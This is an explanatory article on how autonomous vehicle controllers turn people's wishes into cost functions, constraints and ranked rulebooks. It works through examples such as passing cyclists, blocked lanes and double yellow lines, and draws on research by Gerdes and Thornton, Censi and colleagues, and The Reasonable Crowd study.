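# How autonomous vehicle controllers represent what people want

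## What a driving controller optimises

The controller of an autonomous vehicle is the part of its software that picks a path and chooses the steering, braking and acceleration to follow it. It ranks the vehicle's possible actions using costs, rewards, limits and rules, which engineers supply in a form that a computer can evaluate. Together these make up the control objective. The control objective captures only part of the human objective, which is what a person or group wants from the driving, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a passenger wants to reach the station without feeling sick, a cyclist wants room, residents want quiet, and the city wants fewer injuries.

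Driverless taxis already carry the public on a large scale. Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). On each of those miles, a computer repeatedly set how hard the car braked and how much space it left, updating both many times a second.

### From sensors to steering

A vehicle doing 40 km/h on a city street comes up behind a cyclist. Perception software turns the raw signals from the vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, in this case one bicycle 30 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h. Prediction software then estimates where the bicycle may be over the next few seconds, perhaps straight on, perhaps further out into the lane to get round a parked car. These steps describe the street without ranking any outcome as better than another.

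The objective enters at the planning stage. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into three modules. Route planning finds a way from the start to the destination, usually the shortest. Behaviour planning selects a manoeuvre, such as staying behind a cyclist or overtaking. Trajectory planning works out the exact movement for the next few seconds. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to each point, so it fixes speed as well as position. Passing the cyclist at 25 km/h and at 45 km/h are different trajectories, even along the same path. A tracking stage then turns the trajectory into commands. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, these are a target steering angle and steering rate, and a target speed, acceleration and jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt.

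These stages run at different speeds. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) say that decisions such as overtaking or yielding happen over seconds to minutes, path search over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and refining the path into a trajectory over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, with feedback control running underneath at high frequency. They add that real systems often blur the boundaries between stages. With several stages, a vehicle's priorities may not all be set in one place. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds up four costs, for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules, and selects the path with the lowest total. It then passes that path to a tracking controller that has its own cost function.

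In systems that rely on machine learning, much of the objective is set during training, before the vehicle drives on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Waymo trains it partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving on criteria ranging from safety and legality to how smoothly the vehicle turns and how comfortably it brakes. On the road, a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws. Neither of Waymo's posts gives a formula for the rewards, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight a smooth turn has relative to arriving on time.

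Other companies go further and train one "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks, though he has an interest in defending Waymo's rival design. A purely end-to-end system need not contain any code that specifies its priorities, so people have to study its training or behaviour to learn them.

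### Costs, constraints and the planning horizon

A cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, which the controller makes as small as it can. Gammelli and colleagues write the general form as a terminal cost, which depends on where the vehicle ends up, plus a running cost that accumulates along the way:

J = h(final state) + ∫ g(state, control input) dt

A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet. Some constraints come from physics, such as the maximum steering angle of the front wheels. Designers add others, such as staying on the road. (A soft constraint is one that the vehicle may break for a penalty.) Among the trajectories that meet every constraint, the controller looks for the one that scores best on its objective, but there may be no such trajectory.

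The textbook uses a racing car as its example. The cost is lap time alone, and the main constraint is to stay on the track. In the solution, the car runs at full throttle and steers at its physical limit, which is optimal by the formula but, as the authors note, may not make for a comfortable ride. Because the cost does not include comfort, the optimal solution sacrifices any amount of it for even a tiny gain in time. The same applies to anything else the designer leaves out of the cost and constraints.

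No controller can optimise a whole drive in advance, because the street keeps changing, so controllers usually use model predictive control. The controller measures the vehicle's current state and uses a model of the vehicle to compute the best sequence of inputs over a fixed period ahead, called the planning horizon. It applies only the first input, then measures again, moves the horizon forward by one step and recomputes the sequence. Each new plan can therefore account for changes such as a cyclist wobbling.

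Replanning makes the method robust, but it also makes the driving depend less directly on the cost function. If the controller plans only two seconds ahead, a plan to overtake the cyclist could end with the vehicle still on the wrong side of the road, and an oncoming van four seconds away would add nothing to the cost unless the terminal cost accounted for it. The vehicle also follows only the first step of each plan before replanning, so the resulting drive may match none of the plans. A cost function can therefore rank individual plans sensibly and still produce poor driving overall.

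Horizons are short in practice. Autoware's *MPC Lateral Controller*, a design document for its steering module, lists a default horizon of 70 steps of 0.1 seconds in an older build. That is seven seconds, or about 78 metres of road at 40 km/h.

### How a weight settles a choice

Most cost functions add several terms together, and a weight sets how much each term counts against the others. A simple steering controller needs only two:

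J = C1 × (sum of squared path errors) + C2 × (sum of squared steering changes)

The path error is the distance between the vehicle and the line it should follow, measured at a series of moments within the horizon. The steering change is the difference in steering angle from one moment to the next. Squaring gives one large error a larger penalty than several small ones with the same total.

Suppose the vehicle has drifted from the middle of its lane and the controller compares two ways back. Path A returns quickly with sharp steering, and its sums are 0.10 for path error and 0.04 for steering. Path B drifts back gently, with 0.50 and 0.01. With C1 fixed at 1, the outcome depends on C2:

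| Weight on steering changes (C2) | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | A |
| 13.3 | 0.10 + 0.53 = 0.63 | 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63 | tie |
| 20 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | B |

The street, the car and the two paths are the same in every row. The choice flips at C2 = 0.40 / 0.03, or about 13.3, because path B has 0.03 less steering but 0.40 more path error. Whoever sets C2 therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a gentler ride, even if they think of it as just tuning the controller.

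Working controllers have the same structure with more terms. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses a cost function that penalises departures from a reference trajectory, departures from reference control inputs, and changes in the inputs from step to step, weighting each separately. Autoware lists default weights of 0.1 for sideways error, 1.0 for departures from the reference steering angle and 5.0 for a heading-error term that grows with speed. The terms measure different quantities, so their weights can't be compared directly. The term nearest to C2 in the example, a penalty on sideways jerk, has a default weight of zero, so smoothness depends on the other terms and on filters. These defaults suit a Lexus RX 450h below 40 km/h. For other cases, the documentation suggests one simple method, raising the weight on sideways error until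 the vehicle begins to oscillate, which tests stability without any input from passengers.

Drivers can sometimes influence what the controller optimises. In openpilot, a driver-assistance system that needs a supervising human, the driver can pick a "personality". The aggressive setting follows the car ahead more closely and accelerates and brakes harder, while the relaxed one leaves a larger gap. The *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* passes this choice to the function that sets the controller's weights, using values the developers chose in advance.

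It is hard to judge from simulation alone whether a controller's parameters and constraints match what riders want. Engineers who built a self-driving taxi with model predictive control report, on the website of the software vendor MathWorks, that velocity changes looked smooth in their simulation plots, but the acceleration and braking were plainly too harsh in the first tests in the car. They went through several rounds of adjusting parameters and constraints, including the limits on acceleration and jerk. This is one team's account on a vendor's site, but it shows how easily a controller that looks smooth in simulation can be uncomfortable for riders.

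### One idea under several names

Control engineers minimise a cost, while researchers in reinforcement learning maximise a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how closely the vocabularies correspond. They start from the policy, which is a rule that gives, for every situation, the probability of each action the vehicle might take. Following a policy produces trajectories. A reward function gives a number to each step of a trajectory, and the sum of those numbers is the trajectory's return:

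G(trajectory) = R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(last step)

The average of G over many drives measures how good the policy is. Utility theory calls G utility, and "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms and the plain word "score" mean nearly the same thing. Control theory flips the sign of G and calls the result cost, so a flaw in a cost function is also a flaw in the equivalent reward function.

The scores by which researchers compare driving systems belong to the same family. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that takes a planned trajectory and simulates it for a few seconds among road users who do not react to it. Its score runs from 0 to 1:

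Score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on drivable area) × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two factors act like constraints, because causing a collision or leaving the road brings the whole score to zero. The rest is a weighted sum. An otherwise perfect trajectory scores 10/12, or 0.83, if it either fails completely on comfort or makes only 60% of the possible progress. *NAVSIM* took these weights from an earlier planner's cost function and uses them to compare planners. *ReactDrive* (2026) still reports results with them unchanged.

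*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes an extended version of the score. In this version, the trajectory under test loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver in the recording also broke.

### What a single number has to hold

Two terms were enough for steering within a lane. For driving as a whole, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. They also include the vehicle's effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that builds and maintains the roads, pollution and the climate. A designer has to find a measure for each attribute and combine the measures into one number.

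The stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests the driving affects, are just as varied. The authors list passengers and other customers, taxi and ride-sharing firms, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. The right weight for each interest may differ between manufacturers and, for the same car, between regions with different driving cultures. The authors suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or a single one that takes the context as an input.

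There is also no accepted measure of how well an objective fits its stakeholders' interests. Knox and colleagues looked for research on measuring this and found none, nor any formal account of what practitioners do instead. By their informal account, designers train a system, watch it drive and adjust the objective if they dislike what they see. Knox and colleagues found flaws in most of the published reward functions they reviewed, which suggests that this process is not enough.

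Part of the difficulty is that "what people want" can mean preferences, goals or values. A preference is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another, for example that this stop was gentler than that one. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as being at the station by nine. A value is a lasting standard by which people judge goals and preferences, for example that a stranger's safety matters more than punctuality. An engineer can translate a goal fairly easily into a required end point or a terminal cost. Preferences are harder to translate because they only rank trajectories. If a passenger tries both paths in the steering example and prefers B, the engineer learns that C2 should exceed 13.3. A C2 of 1,400 fits that answer as well as a C2 of 14, but it would let the car wander far from its line before it steered. Values are harder still, since people rarely state them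 as quantities and often disagree about them.

Engineers can write the objective themselves, as weights, constraints or a ranked list of rules. Or they can have software infer it from recordings of how people drive or from people's judgements of which drive is better.

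## Writing priorities as costs and constraints

An engineer who writes a control objective by hand has to decide whether to express each wish as a cost, to be weighed against other costs, or as a constraint, which sets a limit. Smooth steering is usually a cost, because a slightly sharper turn is acceptable if it gains something else. Not hitting pedestrians seems to call for a constraint. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) points out that moral philosophers make much the same distinction, and uses philosophical theories to work out which wishes should be costs and which should be constraints. Chris Gerdes is a mechanical engineer whose laboratory at Stanford University builds self-driving test cars, and Sarah Thornton was his doctoral student.

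A controller that adds up the costs of each trajectory and picks the one with the lowest total resembles consequentialist theories, which judge an action by its outcomes. Because it recalculates for every situation, Gerdes and Thornton compare it to act consequentialism, which assesses each act separately. A constraint resembles a duty in deontological theories, which judge an action by whether it respects duties. It rules out a trajectory however well that trajectory scores on everything else.

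Virtue ethics bases decisions on what a person of good character would do, and Gerdes and Thornton apply it by adjusting weights to suit the vehicle's role. A driverless taxi might give passenger comfort a high weight, as a good chauffeur would. An ambulance might keep wider margins from pedestrians and other vehicles, in the spirit of the doctor's oath to do no harm. In the earlier example of a car that has drifted from the middle of its lane, the taxi's designers might set C2 at 20, and the car would move back gently.

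Gerdes and Thornton doubt that one cost function can represent all of a vehicle's ethics. If the function counts total damage to everyone, the car may injure its own passengers to spare others. If it mainly protects the passengers, the car may give little weight to pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the people inside less than hitting another car does. They therefore recommend combining costs with constraints.

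### Why a very large weight is a poor substitute for a rule

Engineers could try to replace constraints with a very large cost for collisions. Suppose the cost is the squared path error plus 1,000,000 times the squared intrusion into a safety zone around a pedestrian, with both distances in metres. One centimetre of intrusion then adds 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 100 to the cost, as much as being ten metres off the path. Perception software can easily shift its estimate of a pedestrian's position by a centimetre from one moment to the next. When the car is close to the edge of the zone, each shift could sharply change the best steering angle.

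Such a formula is also hard for the solver, the program that searches for the lowest cost. The cost forms a valley whose walls curve a million times as sharply as its floor. Many solvers step downhill, and here they must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting between the walls. They therefore make little progress along the floor, where good and poor steering plans differ, and the controller may run out of time before it finds a good one. Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned, and Gerdes and Thornton warn that it can produce rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great.

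They also object that even a penalty of a million implies that enough smooth steering could make up for hitting someone. With a constraint, the car avoids the collision whenever its model contains a way to do so, however harsh the steering. Engineers can also treat a double yellow centre line, which drivers in the United States may not cross to overtake, as a constraint.

### When every option breaks a rule

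Constraints can conflict. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a van pulls out 17 metres ahead and the only free space is across a double yellow line, no trajectory meets every constraint. The problem is infeasible, and a solver that accepts only permitted trajectories returns none, even though the car is still moving. Each extra constraint makes infeasibility more likely. *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC*, a paper on model predictive control, adds that disturbances make infeasibility a particular risk, and that hard constraints can make a controller overly conservative even when a solution exists.

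Car makers tend to say that they do not program their vehicles for dilemmas. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes replied that a car faced with one will still do something, whether its designers chose that behaviour or it emerged from the rules they programmed.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra number that measures how far the car breaks a constraint. The engineer replaces "distance over the line ≤ 0" with

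distance over the line ≤ s, where s ≥ 0

and adds W × s to the cost. The slack s normally stays at zero. When nothing else works, the solver can raise s and pay the price W for each metre. A larger W on one constraint than on another puts the two in order. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid, in which the car follows its duties until they conflict and then weighs the violations against each other.

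The form of the penalty determines whether a duty holds until that point. Suppose an obstacle juts into the lane, and the car must move 1 metre to the left to leave a proper gap. Moving x metres costs x², because it takes the car off its path. If the engineer penalises the missing part of the gap by its square, with weight p, the total cost is x² + p(1 − x)², which is lowest at x = p/(1 + p). With p = 1 the car moves half a metre, and with p = 99 it moves 0.99 metres. For any finite p, the car moves less than the full metre, even though nothing prevents it from moving that far.

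If the penalty is instead proportional to the shortfall, the total is x² + q(1 − x). With q = 1 the car again moves half a metre, but with any q of 2 or more it moves the full metre.

Control engineers call the second kind of penalty exact if it is large enough to make the controller meet the constraint whenever it can. According to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, engineers typically achieve this by including a linear term like the one with q. If the term is too small, the penalty may not be exact, and the paper gives an example in which a large term can also be harmful. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* observes that engineers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error. So two programmers can both write "keep one metre away" as a soft constraint, but depending on the penalties they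 choose, one car will keep that distance whenever it can while the other goes slightly closer on every pass.

### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton tested the different encodings in simulation, changing only the treatment of the lane boundaries. A car follows the centre of its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder, steering smoothly, until it meets an obstacle that blocks the lane. It can brake to a stop, go round on the left through the oncoming lane, or go round on the right over the shoulder.

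| How the designers encode the boundaries | What the car does | Effect on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Both boundaries are hard constraints or very costly to cross | Stops behind the obstacle | The passengers get no further, and the stopped car makes the blockage bigger for traffic behind |
| The centre line is cheap to cross, as in a passing zone, but collisions stay forbidden | Goes round on the left if no traffic is coming | The car briefly uses the oncoming lane |
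| The centre line is costly to cross, for example where the view ahead is poor, and the shoulder is cheap | Goes round on the right, either at speed or after stopping first | Traffic keeps moving and the car stays out of the oncoming lane |

The chapter leaves out the exact formulas, so its simulations are best read as showing that the encoding alone can change the manoeuvre. They do not establish which manoeuvre is best.

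They also stretch the idea of a soft constraint. In this scene the car can obey every rule by stopping, so an exact penalty would keep it behind the line indefinitely. It goes round only because its designers set the penalty for crossing low enough that progress outweighs it, which makes the line an ordinary cost even if it is labeled a constraint in the code.

WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode* raises the question of how long a car should wait behind a stalled vehicle before crossing the line. With a cost function, the answer depends on the costs assigned to waiting and crossing. If waiting costs 1 per second and crossing costs 200, the car crosses only if it expects to wait more than 200 seconds. It stays behind a refuse lorry that will move off in 40 seconds but goes round a car that has broken down. If the designers lower the cost of crossing to 20,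 it passes the lorry too. If they make the line a hard constraint, it never crosses, however long it has to wait.

The example gets harder when the wait is uncertain. Suppose a stopped van has an even chance of leaving after 30 seconds or after 600. The average wait is 315 seconds, so crossing at once, with a penalty of 200, is better than waiting for the van to leave. But waiting 30 seconds and then crossing only if the van is still there averages 30 + ½ × 200 = 130, which is lower than either. The controller can find this plan only if its designers included waiting to see among the options.

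A short planning horizon can keep the cost of waiting from ever outweighing the cost of crossing. With a horizon of seven seconds, the default in Autoware's steering module, waiting adds at most 7 to any plan's cost, while crossing adds 200. Waiting would have the lower cost each time the car replanned, so the car would never move. To prevent this, the designers need a terminal cost that covers the rest of the wait, or a separate behaviour planner that decides when to overtake.

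Gerdes's group also ran this kind of controller on a real vehicle. Thornton, Pan and colleagues developed the approach with Gerdes in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), and Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes the experiments. A model predictive controller steered an autonomous vehicle along a two-lane road with a double yellow line down the middle and an obstruction in the vehicle's way. The controller's objective combined following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. Thornton used rules and costs to motivate the design choices, and virtue ethics to help set the relative weights. The runs showed how the different choices affected the driving. Like the simulations, they can inform a decision about priorities but don't determine which priorities to choose.

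*A Stanford Professor's Quest to Fix the Major Flaw in Driverless Cars* (NDTV, 2015) describes a similar test at Stanford. A driverless buggy approached sawhorses and traffic cones that stood in for a road crew, next to a double yellow line. It veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones, neither keeping clear of the line nor giving the cones a wide berth. Gerdes told the passenger that it probably hadn't been comfortable. The article does not give the buggy's cost function, but squared penalties can produce this kind of unreasonable compromise between two reasonable choices, stopping and going round. In the example above, the car moves half a metre when it needs to move a whole one.

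### Counting collisions instead of injuries

For constraints to protect people, designers have to define what the car must avoid. Gerdes and Thornton begin with science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. To follow this law, a car would have to work out what counts as harm and which actions cause it. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) describes how a car might then refuse to brake before a crash because braking would first give its occupants whiplash.

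Gerdes and Thornton therefore replace harm with collision, in three ranked rules:

1. Do not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
3. Do not hit anything else, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or rule 2.

A programmer can implement the ranking with slack variables by giving rule 1 the highest penalty and rule 3 the lowest. The car only has to sort objects into categories, which Gerdes and Thornton considered possible with the sensors of 2016, allowing for some mistakes. Estimating injuries would require much more information. A laser scanner may not show how a cyclist is sitting or which way they are facing, so a precise injury forecast would be based on poor data about the person. Because the duty is narrower, the car also need not sacrifice itself in an accident that would otherwise not have involved it.

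This ranking means the car will sometimes do more damage than necessary, because it puts avoiding a minor injury to a pedestrian above avoiding great property damage, even where the injury would do society less harm. Gerdes and Thornton accept this because unavoidable collisions should be very rare, and because people might value a car that clearly puts human life first. But vehicles carry people too, and taken literally, the ranking would have a car hit an oncoming vehicle at speed to avoid grazing a cyclist.

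*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, a 2022 simulation study, took the opposite approach. Its steering controller estimates injuries from the peak deformation of the car and the speed at which it would strike a pedestrian, then converts both into one cost. The version that minimised this cost chose the path with the least severe injuries in every scenario. This result gives limited support for including injuries in the cost, because the study evaluated the controller on the same quantity it was built to minimise. A real car would also have to predict the impact from uncertain sensor data.

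By 2023 Gerdes had moved away from the ranking. In the interview with Stanford HAI, he described work with Ford based on the duty of care that drivers legally owe each other. If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else. He asked why it would be acceptable to swerve into another car whose driver was obeying the law. The 2016 ranking would have the car swerve, but under the duty of care the limit protecting the other driver still applies, even when the alternative is hitting the cyclist. Such a controller needs to know who has a right to be where, and the three categories of object do not include that information. By then Gerdes had also become stricter about traffic law.

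### How far the analogy holds

Ethics may seem to match optimisation more closely than it does, because engineers looking for a theory to program will tend to find the parts of philosophy that already resemble programs. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that rules and maximisation appeal to engineers because computers handle both easily, but that both have shortcomings as ethics for a car.

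A constraint resembles a duty in that no gain elsewhere can justify violating it, but it does not include the reasons for the duty. Gerdes and Thornton note that the same mathematics expresses both a moral limit and an engine's maximum power. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey that sorted systems by moral theory, listed the work of Thornton and colleagues under "configurable ethics" instead of under duties or consequences. That seems right, since the framework can represent almost any set of priorities, including bad ones. It is useful in practice because programmers, regulators and road users can see the priorities and argue about them, as Gerdes and Thornton hoped.

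Uncertainty makes a constraint more like a cost. A pedestrian standing at the kerb might step out, with a chance of perhaps one in a million. If the car must never risk a collision, it can hardly drive down a street with people on it. So the designers choose a probability of collision below which the car may proceed, trading safety against progress as they would by setting a weight.

*Contingency model predictive control for automated vehicles*, another Stanford thesis, partly avoids this problem. The controller computes two plans that begin with the same command. It optimises one for normal driving and constrains the other to stay safe if a particular hazard appears. The car can then drive normally while keeping a safe response available, and engineers don't have to assign the hazard a numerical penalty. They still have to choose which hazards get a second plan.

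Under consequentialism, all the consequences of an act matter, whereas a planner's cost function usually covers one vehicle for a few seconds. For example, a car that hits a helmeted motorcyclist to spare one without a helmet may reduce the harm in that crash but discourage helmet use elsewhere.

Virtue ethics fits least well into costs and constraints. Gerdes and Thornton treat it as a setting inside the optimisation. Goodall, in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, cites a different mapping by Hansson, who found all three theories in radiation protection. Dose limits for each person correspond to duties, and the optimisation of exposure corresponds to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that maximises total benefit. Virtue corresponds to justification, which means asking whether the exposure is warranted. For a car, that would mean asking whether to make the trip or use the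 street at all, which cannot be settled by choosing weights. Hansson's example still supports combining the theories, which Goodall also expected autonomous vehicles to need.

### Costs and constraints in current planners

Researchers still use the mathematics widely, and the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still teaches it. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes existing planners as scoring candidate trajectories on fixed criteria. Its example, an autonomous vehicle stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, is close to the Stanford one. The NAVSIM benchmark's score also combines limits with weighted terms.

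But few of these planners use the philosophy. Their designers choose costs and constraints because solvers can handle them, and seldom describe a weight as a virtue or a limit as a duty.

Learned systems handle trade-offs and limits separately. At Waymo, the trade-offs come from rewards in training, while the validation layer enforces the limits on the road. Engineers can therefore still read and edit the limits, but the trade-offs are harder to inspect and change. In the blocked-lane example, an engineer who raises the penalty for crossing from 200 to 300 knows that the car will wait up to 100 seconds longer before it crosses. With a learned planner, the engineer would have to change the rewards, retrain the model and measure how long the car waits.

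## Ranking rules and deciding when traffic law may bend

With slack variables, an engineer ranks a vehicle's duties by giving each a penalty, and a badly chosen penalty can let a minor duty outweigh a major one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking the duties directly. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. When two rules conflict, the car breaks the lower one, and nobody has to put a number on how much more the higher one matters. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, and wrote that its cars worked in essentially this way.

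### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Each rule is a formula that gives a trajectory a violation score, based partly on how everyone else in the scene moves. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. The choice of formula matters most when the car cannot comply. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If any speeding scores 1, slowing down does not lower the score of a car that has already broken the limit. If the score is the time spent above the limit, shorter breaches score lower. Multiplying that time by the largest excess gives smaller excesses lower scores too. For a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

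Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane, and the rulebook has three rules, from highest to lowest:

1. Do not collide (scored by impact speed in m/s).
2. Stay on your side of the centre line (scored by metres over the line).
3. Leave at least 1 metre when passing a parked vehicle (scored by the shortfall in metres).

| Trajectory | Collision | Centre line | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brakes too late and hits the van | 2 | 0 | 1 |
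| B: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C: crosses the line and leaves a full metre | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D: crosses the line a little | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E: crosses as far as C, but too late | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The comparison starts with the highest rule. Only A involves a collision, so it comes last whatever its other scores. The other four tie at zero, so they are compared on the centre-line rule, which puts B first and D next. C and E tie on that rule at 0.6, and the clearance rule puts C ahead. The full order is B, D, C, E, A. If the designers swap the second and third rules, the order becomes C, D, E, B, A, and the car crosses the line to give the van a full metre. Censi and colleagues planned a similar manoeuvre for their research car, a Renault Zoe. The car passed a stationary vehicle closely when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when the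 ranking was reversed.

A rulebook always gives the car a least bad option, even where conflicting hard constraints would leave it with none. But a strict ranking never lets the car break a higher rule slightly to follow a lower one much better. If the centre line rule ranks second and clearance ranks lower, the car will give up any amount of clearance to avoid crossing the line by one centimetre.

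Weights can imitate a ranking if each rule is either kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software against ranked rules, gives each rule a weight of 2 raised to the number of rules below it. Four strictly ranked rules get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. This stops working when violations come in degrees, because a large breach of a low rule can outweigh a tiny breach of a high one. The weights also grow quickly. With 200 ranked rules, the largest would be about 8 × 10⁵⁹, far beyond the penalty of a million that already caused problems for the solver.

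### Leaving two rules unranked

Designers may not want to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues therefore allow a partial order, and define the comparison so that it still works:

trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Suppose that the centre line and clearance rules both rank below the collision rule, but neither ranks above the other. C still beats A, because it breaks the centre line rule but does better on the collision rule. C also beats E, because they tie on the centre line rule and C leaves more clearance. But B does better than C on the centre line rule and worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them. B, C and D are therefore incomparable. The rulebook excludes A and E and leaves the choice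 among the other three open.

Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Regulators could fix the priorities that matter to the public, after open debate, and manufacturers could settle the rest. A car still has to do something, so its developers add priorities until the order is complete. The paper proves that three kinds of change never reverse a preference that the rulebook already contains:

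- ranking a pair of rules that had no order
- merging rules of equal rank into one score
- adding a new rule below all the others

Rules of the same rank can be merged into one score using a weighted sum, so a ranked system can still use weights within a rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats an ordinary weighted cost function as the special case in which every rule has equal rank.

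In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, but they expected to sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups. They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be settled.

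### Ranked rules and human judgement

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether people agree with how a rulebook ranks ways of driving. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, another self-driving car company. They built 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, and the researchers combined these judgements into one verdict per pair. Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data.

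The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because the decisive rules were clearance on the left and clearance on the right, which the experts had not ranked. On the remaining pairs, it matched the crowd's verdict 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched it 84.1% of the time, and a random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% over all pairs. Helou and colleagues also used a small decision tree for the pairs the rulebook could not compare, and split the results by how much the annotators agreed. Many of the errors fell on pairs where annotators disagreed, with accuracy at 57% where they split 60 to 40 or closer and 87% where more than nine in ten agreed.

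In one scene the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook gave the same answer because its top-ranked rule was to avoid hitting pedestrians. The random forest's answer was to hit the pedestrian, although it matched more of the annotators' verdicts overall than the rulebook did.

In another scene, all 14 annotators rejected the trajectory that the strict ranking selected. It passed far too close to a vehicle on the right, while the alternative strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The ranking selected the close pass because the rulebook placed driving on the correct side above keeping a safe distance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below some threshold, which they would learn from data. In the example of the parked van, designers could score any crossing of less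 than 10 centimetres as zero. They would compare trajectories as before, but someone would have to choose the 10-centimetre threshold.

The study covered sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. It therefore offers little evidence on when a car should break traffic law. Annotators also find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a video.

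Chang and colleagues later tested a new rulebook on the same data. They formalised 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups, so that users could reorder whole groups instead of single rules. Their standard ranking left out progress and comfort, which the data could not test well, and matched 80.9% of the verdicts. Tuning thresholds such as the required clearance raised this to 81.8%. Choosing a separate ranking for each scene raised it to between 85% and 86%, which suggests that people's priorities depend on context. However, Chang and colleagues chose those rankings to fit the annotators' answers, so the figure does not predict how well the method would do in a new scene.

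In one scene, for example, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the standard ranking made it swerve or change lanes to restore its clearance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it. A score based only on distance cannot reflect whether the car or the pedestrian closed the gap.

The wording of a rule also affects the rulebook's choices. The original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre to do so, the rulebook's choice changed in 69 pairs and accuracy fell by two percentage points. A public agreement that one rule outranks another would therefore settle little unless it also specified how to measure a violation.

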